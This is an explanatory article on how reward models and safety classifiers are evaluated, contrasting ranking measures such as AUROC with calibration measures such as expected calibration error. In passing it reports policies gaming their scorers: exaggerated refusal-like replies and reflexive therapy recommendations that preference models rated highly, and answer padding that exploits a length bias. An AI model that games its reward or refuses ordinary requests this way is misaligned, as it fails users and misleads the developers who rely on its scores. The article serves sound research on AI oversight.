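# Ranking ability and calibration in reward models and safety classifiers

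## Reward models, safety classifiers and what their scores are for

A reward model is a machine-learning system that scores how good a language model's answer to a prompt is. A safety classifier scores how likely similar text is to be harmful. Both are scorers, meaning systems that assign a number to text another model wrote. Developers use reward scores mostly to train language models, and harm scores mostly to control what a finished model may show its users. Scorers stand in for human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to obtain for millions of outputs.

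A scorer can be wrong on average, for example by indicating twice as much harm as there is. It can also rank bad answers above good ones. These faults are separate, so the average can stay correct while the ranking gets worse. This can happen when the language model that produces the text changes.

That language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) defines a policy as a function from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. The same prompt may therefore produce a different response each time. A language model builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training changes these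 probabilities, so an updated policy is, for practical purposes, a different source of text from the earlier version.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) divides RLHF into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards higher scores.

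An early large example is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at every turn. In one task, they picked the more helpful response. In another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm, but no scores for individual responses.

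To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two answers to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers a to b is the logistic function of the difference:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the choices people made. A pair contributes a loss of about 0.05 if the chosen answer leads by three points and about 3.05 if it trails by three, so pairs in the wrong order have most of the influence on the parameters.

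The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because each comparison pairs two answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 2 and 1, and two answers to a tax question score 7 and 6. Both pairs correspond to the same 73% preference, and the training objective doesn't imply that the tax answer scoring 6 is better than the cooking answer scoring 2. A raw reward is not a probability. Bai and colleagues call such scores "not directly meaningful", and they had to shift their models' scores to a common mean before comparing one model with another.

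The level of a reward may still carry some information in practice. When the same team scored chatbot replies from an outside dataset, the replies that people had marked as harmful scored clearly lower, even though they came from different conversations. The loss function does not guarantee this, so it may not hold for other models or data.

Some reward models output probabilities. To train an outcome reward model, developers label solutions to a problem as correct or incorrect individually, not in pairs, and train the model to predict the label. Its output estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Lambert describes these models as fairly niche, and most preference training uses Bradley–Terry rewards.

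### How a safety classifier arrives at a probability

Many current safety classifiers are themselves language models. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, studied nine of them under the name guard models. A guard model receives an instruction, the user's request and, where the task is to judge the answer, the answer as well. It then generates a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it picks a token, the network assigns every candidate a raw score, or logit. Taking only the logits of the two verdict words and normalising them gives a probability of harm:

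p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(unsafe) − z(safe))))

This is the logistic function again, now applied to the difference between the logits of two labels for a single text, whereas Bradley–Terry uses the difference between the scores of two texts. A constant added to both logits cancels out, and the result is nominally on the same scale for every prompt. Whether texts scored 0.8 are harmful in eight cases out of ten has to be tested, and the guard models that Liu and colleagues tested were often overconfident.

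Classifiers can check the policy's inputs, its outputs, or both. OpenAI runs a monitor on all inputs to its image generator and on the finished image before the user sees it. Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 also has classifiers on both requests and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), these are smaller AI systems, and when one fires, the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5.

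### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring answer goes to the user or the next training stage. Bai and colleagues mostly used n = 16. A larger n makes the batch more likely to contain a very good answer, but Lambert notes that this helps only if the reward model can separate good answers from bad.

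Group-based reinforcement learning also begins with several answers to one prompt, but it uses all of them. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the common variant GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the answers get −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Training then makes the last answer more probable and the first two less so. Rewards of 101, 102, 103 and 106 would have the same effect, so the arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry reward does not affect training here. Swapping the rewards of the best and worst answers would push the policy in the wrong direction.

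To block requests, a classifier needs a score threshold. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the classifier, Jev, scores each request, and the plain version of the gate blocks every request that scores 0.50 or above. A tiered version blocks requests that score 0.90 or above and passes those below 0.30. For scores in between, the policy writes an answer and Jev scores that too. Of 774 test requests that the policy had answered without the gate, 481 scored at least 0.90 and 79 fell in the middle band, so the tiered version decided about nine in ten using the first score alone.

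Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a developer has to choose which mistakes to tolerate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in its cybersecurity classifiers, which the company set to flag requests it knew were probably benign in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. To reduce both errors at once, a developer has to make the scores rank dangerous requests above benign ones more reliably. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it, and measured about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model. The company attributes this to the classifier better distinguishing benign from dual-use requests, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving to let more requests through, and the 85% figure does not separate the two effects.

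Human reviewers can read only a small part of what a large service produces. A harm score lets them start with the cases most likely to be harmful and work down the queue until they run out of time. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, instead sends reviewers the doubtful cases, which may not be the worst ones. It refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. It sends a remaining prompt to review if the most probable category has a probability of 0.55 or less, and otherwise allows it.

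A developer may also want to measure harm across many outputs, for example to find out what share of last week's outputs broke the rules or whether a new version is safer than the old one. Averaging the harm scores or counting the outputs above a threshold gives an estimate. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), a single classifier both filters the policy's outputs and supplies the safety metrics. This avoids the need for a second classifier, but a harmful output with a low score passes the filter and then counts as harmless in the statistics.

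### The labels behind a test, and what happens when the policy changes

Researchers test a scorer by comparing its scores with reference labels, the judgements that the test treats as the truth. These labels may come from people, from a stronger model acting as judge, or from an answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key to label 25,600 samples in each training run. An answer key gives a definite label, but people often disagree. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

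A good result on such a test holds for the outputs in the test. If developers update or replace the policy, the scorer receives a different distribution of outputs, even if its own parameters stay the same. This change in distribution is called policy shift.

In the Anthropic project, the first preference model (the team's name for a reward model) learned from comparisons between answers of an early assistant. The team then used preference models to select among samples and to train new policies, whose answers no longer resembled the early assistant's. At one stage the new policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure, and the preference models scored these replies highly. In a run from that period, the policy's harmlessness scores were at the far upper end of the range in the comparison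 data, where the preference model had few training examples.

Bai and colleagues partly fixed the exaggerated replies by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also found that their preference models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data in that range. They therefore collected new helpfulness comparisons from their current policies, which they updated about once a week, and retrained both the preference model and the policy. The final preference model ranked 74% of test pairs from the early assistant as people had, compared with 70% from the best-of-n stage and 67% from the policies trained by reinforcement learning. It had trained on data from all three, so unfamiliar text is not the whole explanation. The team thinks better answers are harder to tell apart. The reinforcement learning policies also supplied the fewest helpfulness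 comparisons (22,000, compared with 44,000 and 52,000 from the other two sources), which may account for part of the drop.

With safety classifiers, the shift can happen suddenly and without any training. Liu and colleagues note that Llama-Guard, an open guard model, was trained on responses from internal versions of the Llama language model. Yet anyone can use it to classify responses from another company's model.

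Developers fit the scorer on one distribution of prompts and responses and use it on another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, concludes that high accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore not enough, because optimisation pushes responses toward particular regions of the output space and the scorer has to be reliable there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the mismatch a reward-model generalization gap and gives length as an example. If longer answers tended to win in the comparison data, the policy can learn to pad its answers.

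More data from the old policy would not always close the gap. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when human preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy's outputs people compared. Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each time by nine to one. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, so the fit is a compromise in which common pairs count more than rare ones. If the policy mostly writes a and b, the fitted scores rank a first, c second and b last. If it mostly writes c and a, they rank c first, b second and a last, which reverses the order of a and b although nobody's preferences changed. A scorer in use should therefore be tested on-policy, that is, on outputs sampled from the current policy.

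### The forecaster who always says 20%

Forecasts can be right on average without showing which days are more likely to be wet. In a town where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster announces a 20% chance of rain every morning. Over a year, her forecasts add up to 73 expected rainy days, and about 73 occur. But she gives wet days and dry days the same number, so her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

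Meteorologists treat calibration and ranking ability as separate properties. Their guide *Forecast verification* lists bias, which compares the mean forecast with the mean observation, separately from discrimination, the ability to tell one outcome from the other. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where rain falls every other day. One forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day, and the other forecasts 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are calibrated, meaning that rain follows each forecast as often as the forecast indicates. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) uses a similar pair and calls the constant forecasts "useless". That is a little too harsh. Calibration lets you predict how many events will occur, though not which ones (Höltgen, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities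 as Model Predictions*, 2026), so a reservoir manager who needs only the yearly number of wet days could use the constant forecasts.

A forecaster can also rank days perfectly but be poorly calibrated. Suppose a second forecaster in the first town says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry day. Her forecasts average 44%, more than double the true rate, but every wet day gets a higher forecast than every dry day. Anyone with a record of her forecasts and the weather that followed can learn to read 60% as rain and 40% as dry. The constant forecast can't be corrected this way because it is the same for wet and dry days.

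Suppose a policy writes 10,000 outputs, 200 of them harmful, and a safety classifier gives every output a score of 0.02. The estimated harm rate of 2% is correct, but any threshold blocks either everything or nothing, and sorting a review queue by score does not put the harmful outputs first. Real scorers are rarely this bad, and statisticians measure ranking and calibration separately, for example with AUROC for ranking and expected calibration error for the match between scores and observed rates. But a policy shift can move a working classifier partway towards giving every output the same score, and a developer who watches only the mean score will not notice if that mean stays close to the true harm rate.

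## Ranking ability and how it is measured

Ranking ability, or discrimination, is how reliably a reward model scores better outputs above worse ones, or a safety classifier scores harmful outputs above harmless ones. To measure it, a tester collects outputs with reference labels, forms pairs, and counts how often the scores put a pair in the same order as the labels. The common measures differ in the labels they need, the pairs they include and the credit they give for ties.

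### Pairwise accuracy and AUROC

Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure for reward models, is the share of output pairs that a scorer orders as the reference labels do. It requires knowing only which output in each pair is better. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for one prompt at a time and then averages over prompts. A pair counts as correct if the difference between the two scores has the same sign (+1, 0 or −1) as the difference between the two true rewards, so a tie between outputs of unequal quality counts as wrong. A tester can instead give half a point for such a tie, the average result of breaking it at random. On pairs with a clear winner, a scorer that gives every output the same score gets 0% under the sign rule and 50% under the half-point rule.

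The result also depends on which pairs the tester chooses. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) calculates a similar share from pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect. It finds that the more confident answer is correct more often when the gap in confidence is larger. The same scorer will therefore have lower accuracy on a test set full of close pairs than on one full of easy pairs.

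If the labels sort outputs into two classes, such as harmful and harmless, testers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of positives that a scorer catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive output scores above a random negative one, with half credit for ties:

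AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Suppose two harmful outputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless output. The harmful output scores higher in five pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. A scorer with no ranking ability gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

### Rank correlation and the problem of ties

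Some labels are grades, for example a severity from 0 to 4. Spearman's correlation replaces the scores and the grades with their ranks and then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's correlation, written τ, counts pairs. If C pairs have the same order in both lists and D pairs have opposite orders, the simplest version is

τ_a = (C − D) / (number of pairs)

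Both correlations run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Ties prevent τ_a from reaching 1, so a common variant, τ_b, adjusts the denominator. If T_h pairs tie only in the human grades and T_m pairs tie only in the scores,

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m))

This adjustment has its own weakness, which *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) illustrates with six items. The human grades are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it orders only the last pair wrongly. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it separates four items that people graded equally. Their τ_b values are nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues prefer pairwise accuracy that also counts correctly predicted ties as right. By that measure, the scorers get 14 and 9 of the 15 pairs right.

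Averaging the correlations for individual prompts creates a bigger problem. If every output to a prompt has the same score, neither Spearman's correlation nor τ_b is defined, and testers usually leave that prompt out. Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of an automatic translation metric into a few equal-width buckets, which created many ties. Fewer groups of translations then had a defined correlation, and the average over the remaining groups rose substantially. A reward model could thus appear to improve when it stops distinguishing between difficult answers. Testers can avoid this by giving half credit for ties or by reporting how many prompts they left out.

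Some evidence from training also supports using pairwise accuracy for reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested how well several measures of a reward model predicted how much people liked the language models trained on it. Accuracy was the best predictor, while Spearman's and Kendall's correlations had almost no relation to the result. However, those correlations were for rankings of whole language models, so the finding is little evidence about rank correlation between answers to one prompt.

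Applying the same strictly increasing function to every score changes none of these measures, because it preserves the order of every pair and every tie. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no patient would then reach the 10% risk at which doctors often recommend more extensive surgery.

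To preserve the ranking of outputs, a function applied to their scores must be strictly increasing and the same for every output. Rounding, for example, is not strictly increasing and can create ties. Bradley–Terry rewards include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so a test that pools these scores across prompts may be measuring the constants.

### Pooled and within-prompt ranking

A tester can pool outputs from all prompts and compare any positive with any negative, or compare only outputs from the same prompt. The two methods can give very different results.

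Suppose a policy generates ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. Outputs are harmful 90% of the time for half the prompts (the risky ones) and 10% of the time for the rest (the safer ones). A scorer looks only at the prompt, and gives 0.9 to every output from a risky prompt and 0.1 to every output from a safer one. It is fully calibrated, since 90% of the outputs scored 0.9 are harmful and 10% of those scored 0.1 are. A random harmful output has a 90% chance of coming from a risky prompt, and a random harmless output has a 90% chance of coming from a safer one. If we pair a random harmful output with a random harmless one, the harmful output therefore scores higher in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. Another 18% are ties, which count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within each prompt, all ten scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.50.

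With exactly nine harmful outputs per risky prompt and one per safer prompt, there are 25 million pairs of a harmful and a harmless output. Only 9,000 of them come from a single prompt. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × within-prompt AUROC + (1 − w) × between-prompt AUROC

Here w is the share of positive–negative pairs that come from the same prompt (0.036% in the example). A test set with one output per prompt has w = 0, so it cannot measure within-prompt ranking.

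Real data show the same pattern. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors of whether a language-model agent will fail a multi-step task, using data in which agents attempted the same task repeatedly. On one large set of coding tasks, a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. A predictor that used the first five turns of each attempt had a lower pooled AUROC, 0.686, but a higher within-task AUROC, 0.543. Choosing between them by pooled AUROC would therefore select the first predictor, which cannot distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.

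Bulut reconstructed a published method that uses a model's internal signals to predict whether its answer will be correct. After four tokens, the reconstruction had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 across problems, but an AUROC of 0.496, about chance, among answers to the same problem. Neither study tested reward models or safety classifiers, but pooled and within-problem AUROC are calculated the same way for any score.

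The prompt is a useful cue for safety classifiers because harmful requests are often easier to recognise than harmful answers, but a prompt and its response often differ in harmfulness. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 prompt–response pairs from seven language models. The prompt and response labels agreed on only 50.46% of pairs, and only about 8.5% of prompts drew a harmful response from any of the models. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, compared a classifier's verdicts on responses with and without the prompt in view. Harmful prompts led the classifier to flag responses largely regardless of what they contained. As more language models learn to refuse harmful requests, such a classifier will rank more harmless refusals among the most harmful responses.

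Testers also have to decide how to average over prompts. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives every question equal weight, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each task by its number of pairs. If a prompt with five harmful and five harmless outputs has an AUROC of 0.6, and a prompt with one harmful and nine harmless outputs has an AUROC of 1, the average is 0.80 with equal weights and 0.71 when weighted by pairs. Both methods exclude prompts whose outputs all have the same label, because they provide no pairs. This can remove much of the data. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy's eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of training groups.

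Zhou and colleagues applied this distinction to language models' certainty, calculated from the probabilities of the tokens they generate. For all five models and all four ways of calculating it, certainty was a better guide to which questions a model would often get right than to which of its answers to a single question were correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question AUROC was close to chance with all four calculations.

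A pooled AUROC can also hide differences between topics. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports a language model whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, slightly worse than chance, on natural science.

Ranking can also be measured for one version of a policy or across versions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, built a value model that predicts whether a policy will solve a prompt before the policy answers. The model, also called V0, receives a record of the policy's successes and failures, called the context. The researchers use AUROC within one context to measure how well V0 ranks different prompts for the same checkpoint, or saved version, of a policy. To measure ordering across contexts, they take one prompt and two checkpoints and test whether V0 gives the higher score to the checkpoint that solves the prompt more often.

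A value model that uses only the policy's overall strength gives every prompt in a context the same value, so it scores 0.5 within a context but does well across contexts. Comparisons within a context are between different prompts. In training runs with a small reasoning model as the policy, Zhang and colleagues compared a conventional value model, updated as the policy changed, with one retrained from scratch at every step. The conventional model was better within a context (0.840 against 0.757) but worse across contexts (0.675 against 0.876). The same distinction applies to scorers of finished outputs. For example, a safety classifier could rank each policy version's outputs well and still give higher harm scores to the safer version.

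### Ranking at the top of the range

AUROC averages over all positive–negative pairs, but many uses of a score depend only on the outputs with the highest scores. The simplest check is to look at those outputs alone. In tests of the reward from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 87% of the maths answers with a raw score above 0.9 were correct, compared with 74% of the programming answers. A lower overall success rate does not explain the weaker programming result, because the programming answers were more often correct overall (60% against 36%). Rescaling the scores would change which answers are above a fixed cutoff like this one. Taking the top 5% of outputs instead avoids that problem.

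For best-of-n sampling, a tester can measure how often the top-scored answer is the best one. On the policy's own answers during training, the reward from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* had a pooled AUROC of 0.956. But when only one of eight answers to a problem was correct, it ranked that answer first just 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The reward was useful, but far less reliable than the AUROC might suggest. If the only correct answer came second in every group, the within-prompt AUROC would still be 6/7, or 0.86, even though best-of-8 would never select that answer. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also accounts for how much true reward a wrong choice loses. Its best-of-5 measure compares the improvement in true reward from choosing with the reward model to the improvement from choosing with the true reward.

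A reward model that selects the top answer well does not necessarily rank the other answers well. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models for software agents that improved best-of-n results by 4.7% and 4.5% but differed in AUROC by 0.095. Reinforcement learning progressed smoothly with the higher-AUROC model but became unstable and collapsed with the other. The lower-AUROC model was also about three times worse calibrated, so the comparison does not show that poor ranking alone caused the collapse.

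A safety classifier blocks the outputs it scores highest. Suppose a policy generates 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful. Scorer A ranks 196 harmless outputs first, perhaps news reports that quote threats, then all 200 harmful outputs, then the other 9,604 harmless ones. Scorer B ranks 196 of the harmful outputs first, then all 9,800 harmless ones, then the remaining four harmful ones. Both scorers have an AUROC of 0.98.

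Suppose the developer is willing to block at most 1% of harmless outputs, or 98. At this limit, Scorer A has a recall (the share of harmful outputs caught) of 0%, because everything it blocks is harmless, while Scorer B has a recall of 98%. The scorers also differ in partial AUROC, the area under only part of the curve. For false-positive rates between 0 and 1%, Scorer A has none of the possible area and Scorer B has 98% of it.

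Van Calster and colleagues advise against partial AUROC for medical decisions. They argue that the error rate a doctor should tolerate depends on how common the disease is and on the rate of the other kind of error, so a limit set in advance has no basis in decision theory. This objection is weaker when a service has a fixed limit on how much harmless text it can block. Even then, recall at that limit is easier to interpret than partial AUROC.

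### When harm is rare

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and testers usually summarise it as average precision. To calculate this, they go down the ranking from the highest score, note the precision at each harmful output, and average these values. Scorer A has an average precision of about 0.31, and Scorer B about 0.98. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for medical image analysis, gives a similar simulated example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

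Such examples have led many researchers to recommend precision–recall measures whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that rarity is not the right criterion. If t is the score of a random harmful output and FPR(t) is the share of harmless outputs that score above it, then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(harmless) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

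AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, and E is the average over harmful outputs. The extra division gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where few outputs score above t. Swapping two wrongly ordered neighbouring outputs always raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more if the pair is higher in the ranking. The choice between the two metrics should therefore depend on which mistakes matter most. McDermott and colleagues also prove that when positives are very rare in one group, the correction that raises AUPRC most tends to involve only outputs from the other group. A developer who tunes a classifier for AUPRC may therefore neglect a language or topic in which harm is rare.

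*Resolving power* (2023) adds that the two areas can disagree on which of two scorers is better only if the scorers' curves cross. The precision–recall curve is also harder to estimate from a small sample with few positives.

The main drawback of average precision for a changing policy is that it changes with the harm rate. A random scorer has an AUROC of 0.5 at any harm rate, but its average precision roughly equals the harm rate. Suppose training cuts the number of harmful outputs in the example from 200 to 20, and Scorer A still ranks them just below the same 196 harmless ones. Its AUROC stays at 0.98, but its average precision falls from 0.31 to 0.05. Testers should reweight the samples to the same harm rate before comparing policy versions by average precision.

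F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, depends on both the share of outputs that are harmful and the threshold. A classifier that flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.92 if half of all outputs are harmful, 0.41 if 2% are, and 0.07 if 0.2% are. If the developer divides all scores by 100 and keeps the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags nothing and F1 drops to zero, although the outputs are still ranked in the same order. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their criteria. The first is that a measure's expected value should be best when the predictions are the true probabilities. The second is that a measure should either be purely statistical or weigh the costs of errors properly.

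### What each measure detects and misses

Measures based only on harmful and harmless labels count a mild violation the same as a severe one, unless the tester adds weights for severity.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy within a prompt | Wrong order between answers to the same prompt | The size of score gaps; whether scores are comparable between prompts |
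| Pooled AUROC | Weak separation of positives and negatives across the whole test set | Loss of within-prompt ranking; failures confined to the top or to one topic |
| Within-prompt AUROC | Inability to tell good from bad outputs to one prompt | Wrong order between prompts; prompts whose outputs all have the same label |
| Spearman's and Kendall's correlations | Disagreement with graded labels | Prompts with constant scores, if testers drop them; where in the range the errors lie |
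| Ordering across policy versions | Wrong order between versions on the same prompt | Wrong order among the outputs of one version |
| Accuracy among high-scoring outputs | Bad outputs with high scores | Good outputs with low scores; changes in the harm or success rate can look like changes in ranking |
| Chance that the top-scored of n is best | Poor selection in best-of-n sampling | The order of all the other answers |
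| Partial AUROC | Weak ranking within a chosen range of error rates | Errors outside that range |
| Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate | Harmful outputs that escape a strict limit on wrongful blocking | Ranking at other limits; the precision of the flagged set |
| Average precision or AUPRC | Harmless outputs near the top of the ranking | Whether a change comes from the ranking or from the harm rate |
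| F1 | Poor balance of precision and recall at one threshold | Whether a change comes from the ranking, the harm rate or the threshold |

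## Calibration, and how it can survive the loss of ranking

Calibration is the match between scores and how often harm or a correct answer occurs. This match may hold only on average over all outputs, or it may hold at every score.

A new example shows the difference. A policy writes 100 outputs, 20 of them harmful. Scorer A, a safety classifier, scores 20 outputs at 0.80, 16 of them harmful, and the other 80 at 0.05, four of them harmful. Its average score is 0.20, which is the true harm rate. Of the 1,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless output, it orders 1,216 correctly, ties on 368 and gets 16 wrong, so its AUROC is 0.875.

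Developers then update the policy. The classifier, called Scorer B when it scores these outputs, again gives 0.80 to 20 outputs and 0.05 to 80. Again, 20 outputs are harmful. Only four of them are in the high-scoring group, and the other 16 are in the low-scoring group. The average score still equals the harm rate, 0.20. But one output in five is harmful in each group, so a high score no longer indicates a greater chance of harm, and the AUROC is 0.50.

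### Levels of calibration

Medical statisticians have a ladder of definitions for risk models, which Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, set out. Mean calibration, at the bottom, requires only that the average predicted risk equal the average true risk. Weak calibration requires that a straight line fitted to the calibration plot have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Moderate calibration requires the right rate at every predicted risk. For a safety classifier with score S, that is

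P(harmful | S = s) = s for every s

This is full calibration. Strong calibration, at the top, requires the right probability for every combination of inputs.

Full calibration implies mean calibration, because averaging the formula over all scores gives the harm rate, but the reverse is false. Scorer A is fully calibrated, since 16 of 20 is 80% and 4 of 80 is 5%. Scorer B has mean calibration but not even weak calibration, because a line fitted to its two groups would be flat.

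Strong calibration is unattainable in practice. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) wrote in the title of their abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that it "occurs only in utopia". It would be extremely demanding for a scorer of text, because almost every text is a unique combination of inputs, and if its reference label is fixed, the right probability is 0 or 1. A strongly calibrated scorer would therefore rank perfectly. Full calibration is a much weaker requirement, and a scorer can meet it by giving every output the harm rate.

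### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a scorer is from full calibration. A tester sorts the outputs into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the observed harm rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |average score in bin k − harm rate in bin k|

Scorer A has an ECE of 0. Scorer B is 0.60 too high on a fifth of the outputs and 0.15 too low on the rest, so its ECE is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.24. The two errors cancel in the mean, but they add up in ECE because it uses absolute values.

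This works only if the bins keep the two groups apart. With a single bin from 0 to 1, ECE is the gap between the mean score and the harm rate, and Scorer B gets a perfect 0. The choice among more realistic bins also matters. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots the observed rate against the forecast probability for one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven equal bins. The three plots look drastically different. Chance also creates gaps. If 20 outputs each have an 80% probability of being harmful, the number of harmful outputs has a standard deviation of 1.8, so even a fully calibrated scorer will rarely have an ECE of exactly 0 on a small sample.

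### Harm scores and confidence

Testers sometimes compute ECE from a classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. A harm score of 0.05, for example, gives a verdict of "safe" with a confidence of 0.95. Confidence is calibrated if verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, which is a different property from having a calibrated harm score.

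Suppose a classifier gives a harm score of 0.9 to 100 outputs, of which 80 are harmful, and 0.1 to another 100, of which none are. Its confidence in every verdict is 0.9, and 180 of its 200 verdicts are right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its average harm score is 0.50, while the true harm rate is 0.40. The scores overstate harm in both groups, which makes the classifier overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, and these two errors in confidence cancel out.

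Confidence can also reveal a fault that doesn't show in the mean harm score. Scorer B's average confidence is 0.92 (0.80 for 20 outputs and 0.95 for 80), yet only 68 of its 100 verdicts are right. It is therefore hard to interpret a report that a classifier is "calibrated" without knowing whether the tester used the harm score or the confidence.

### Calibration for reward models

If a reward model outputs a probability of success, the definitions apply directly. Shum and colleagues give the example of a reward of 0.9 for solutions that are correct only 60% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the size of the reward affects the update, so the policy would be trained as if its actions were worth more than they are.

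The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into a probability, though the rewards themselves are not probabilities. A reward model is calibrated in the pairwise sense if, among pairs for which the formula gives "*a* preferred to *b*" a probability of *p*, people prefer *a* to *b* in a fraction *p* of them.

If a tester lists the answers in each pair in random order, comparing the average prediction with the average outcome can't show whether a reward model is calibrated. The probabilities of "a preferred to b" and "b preferred to a" add up to 1, so both averages are about 50%, however bad the reward model is. The tester has to put the higher-scoring answer first in every pair and then compare the average predicted probability with the pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which people preferred that answer.

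### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration replaces raw scores with probabilities fitted on a small labelled sample. Platt scaling uses two parameters:

p = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

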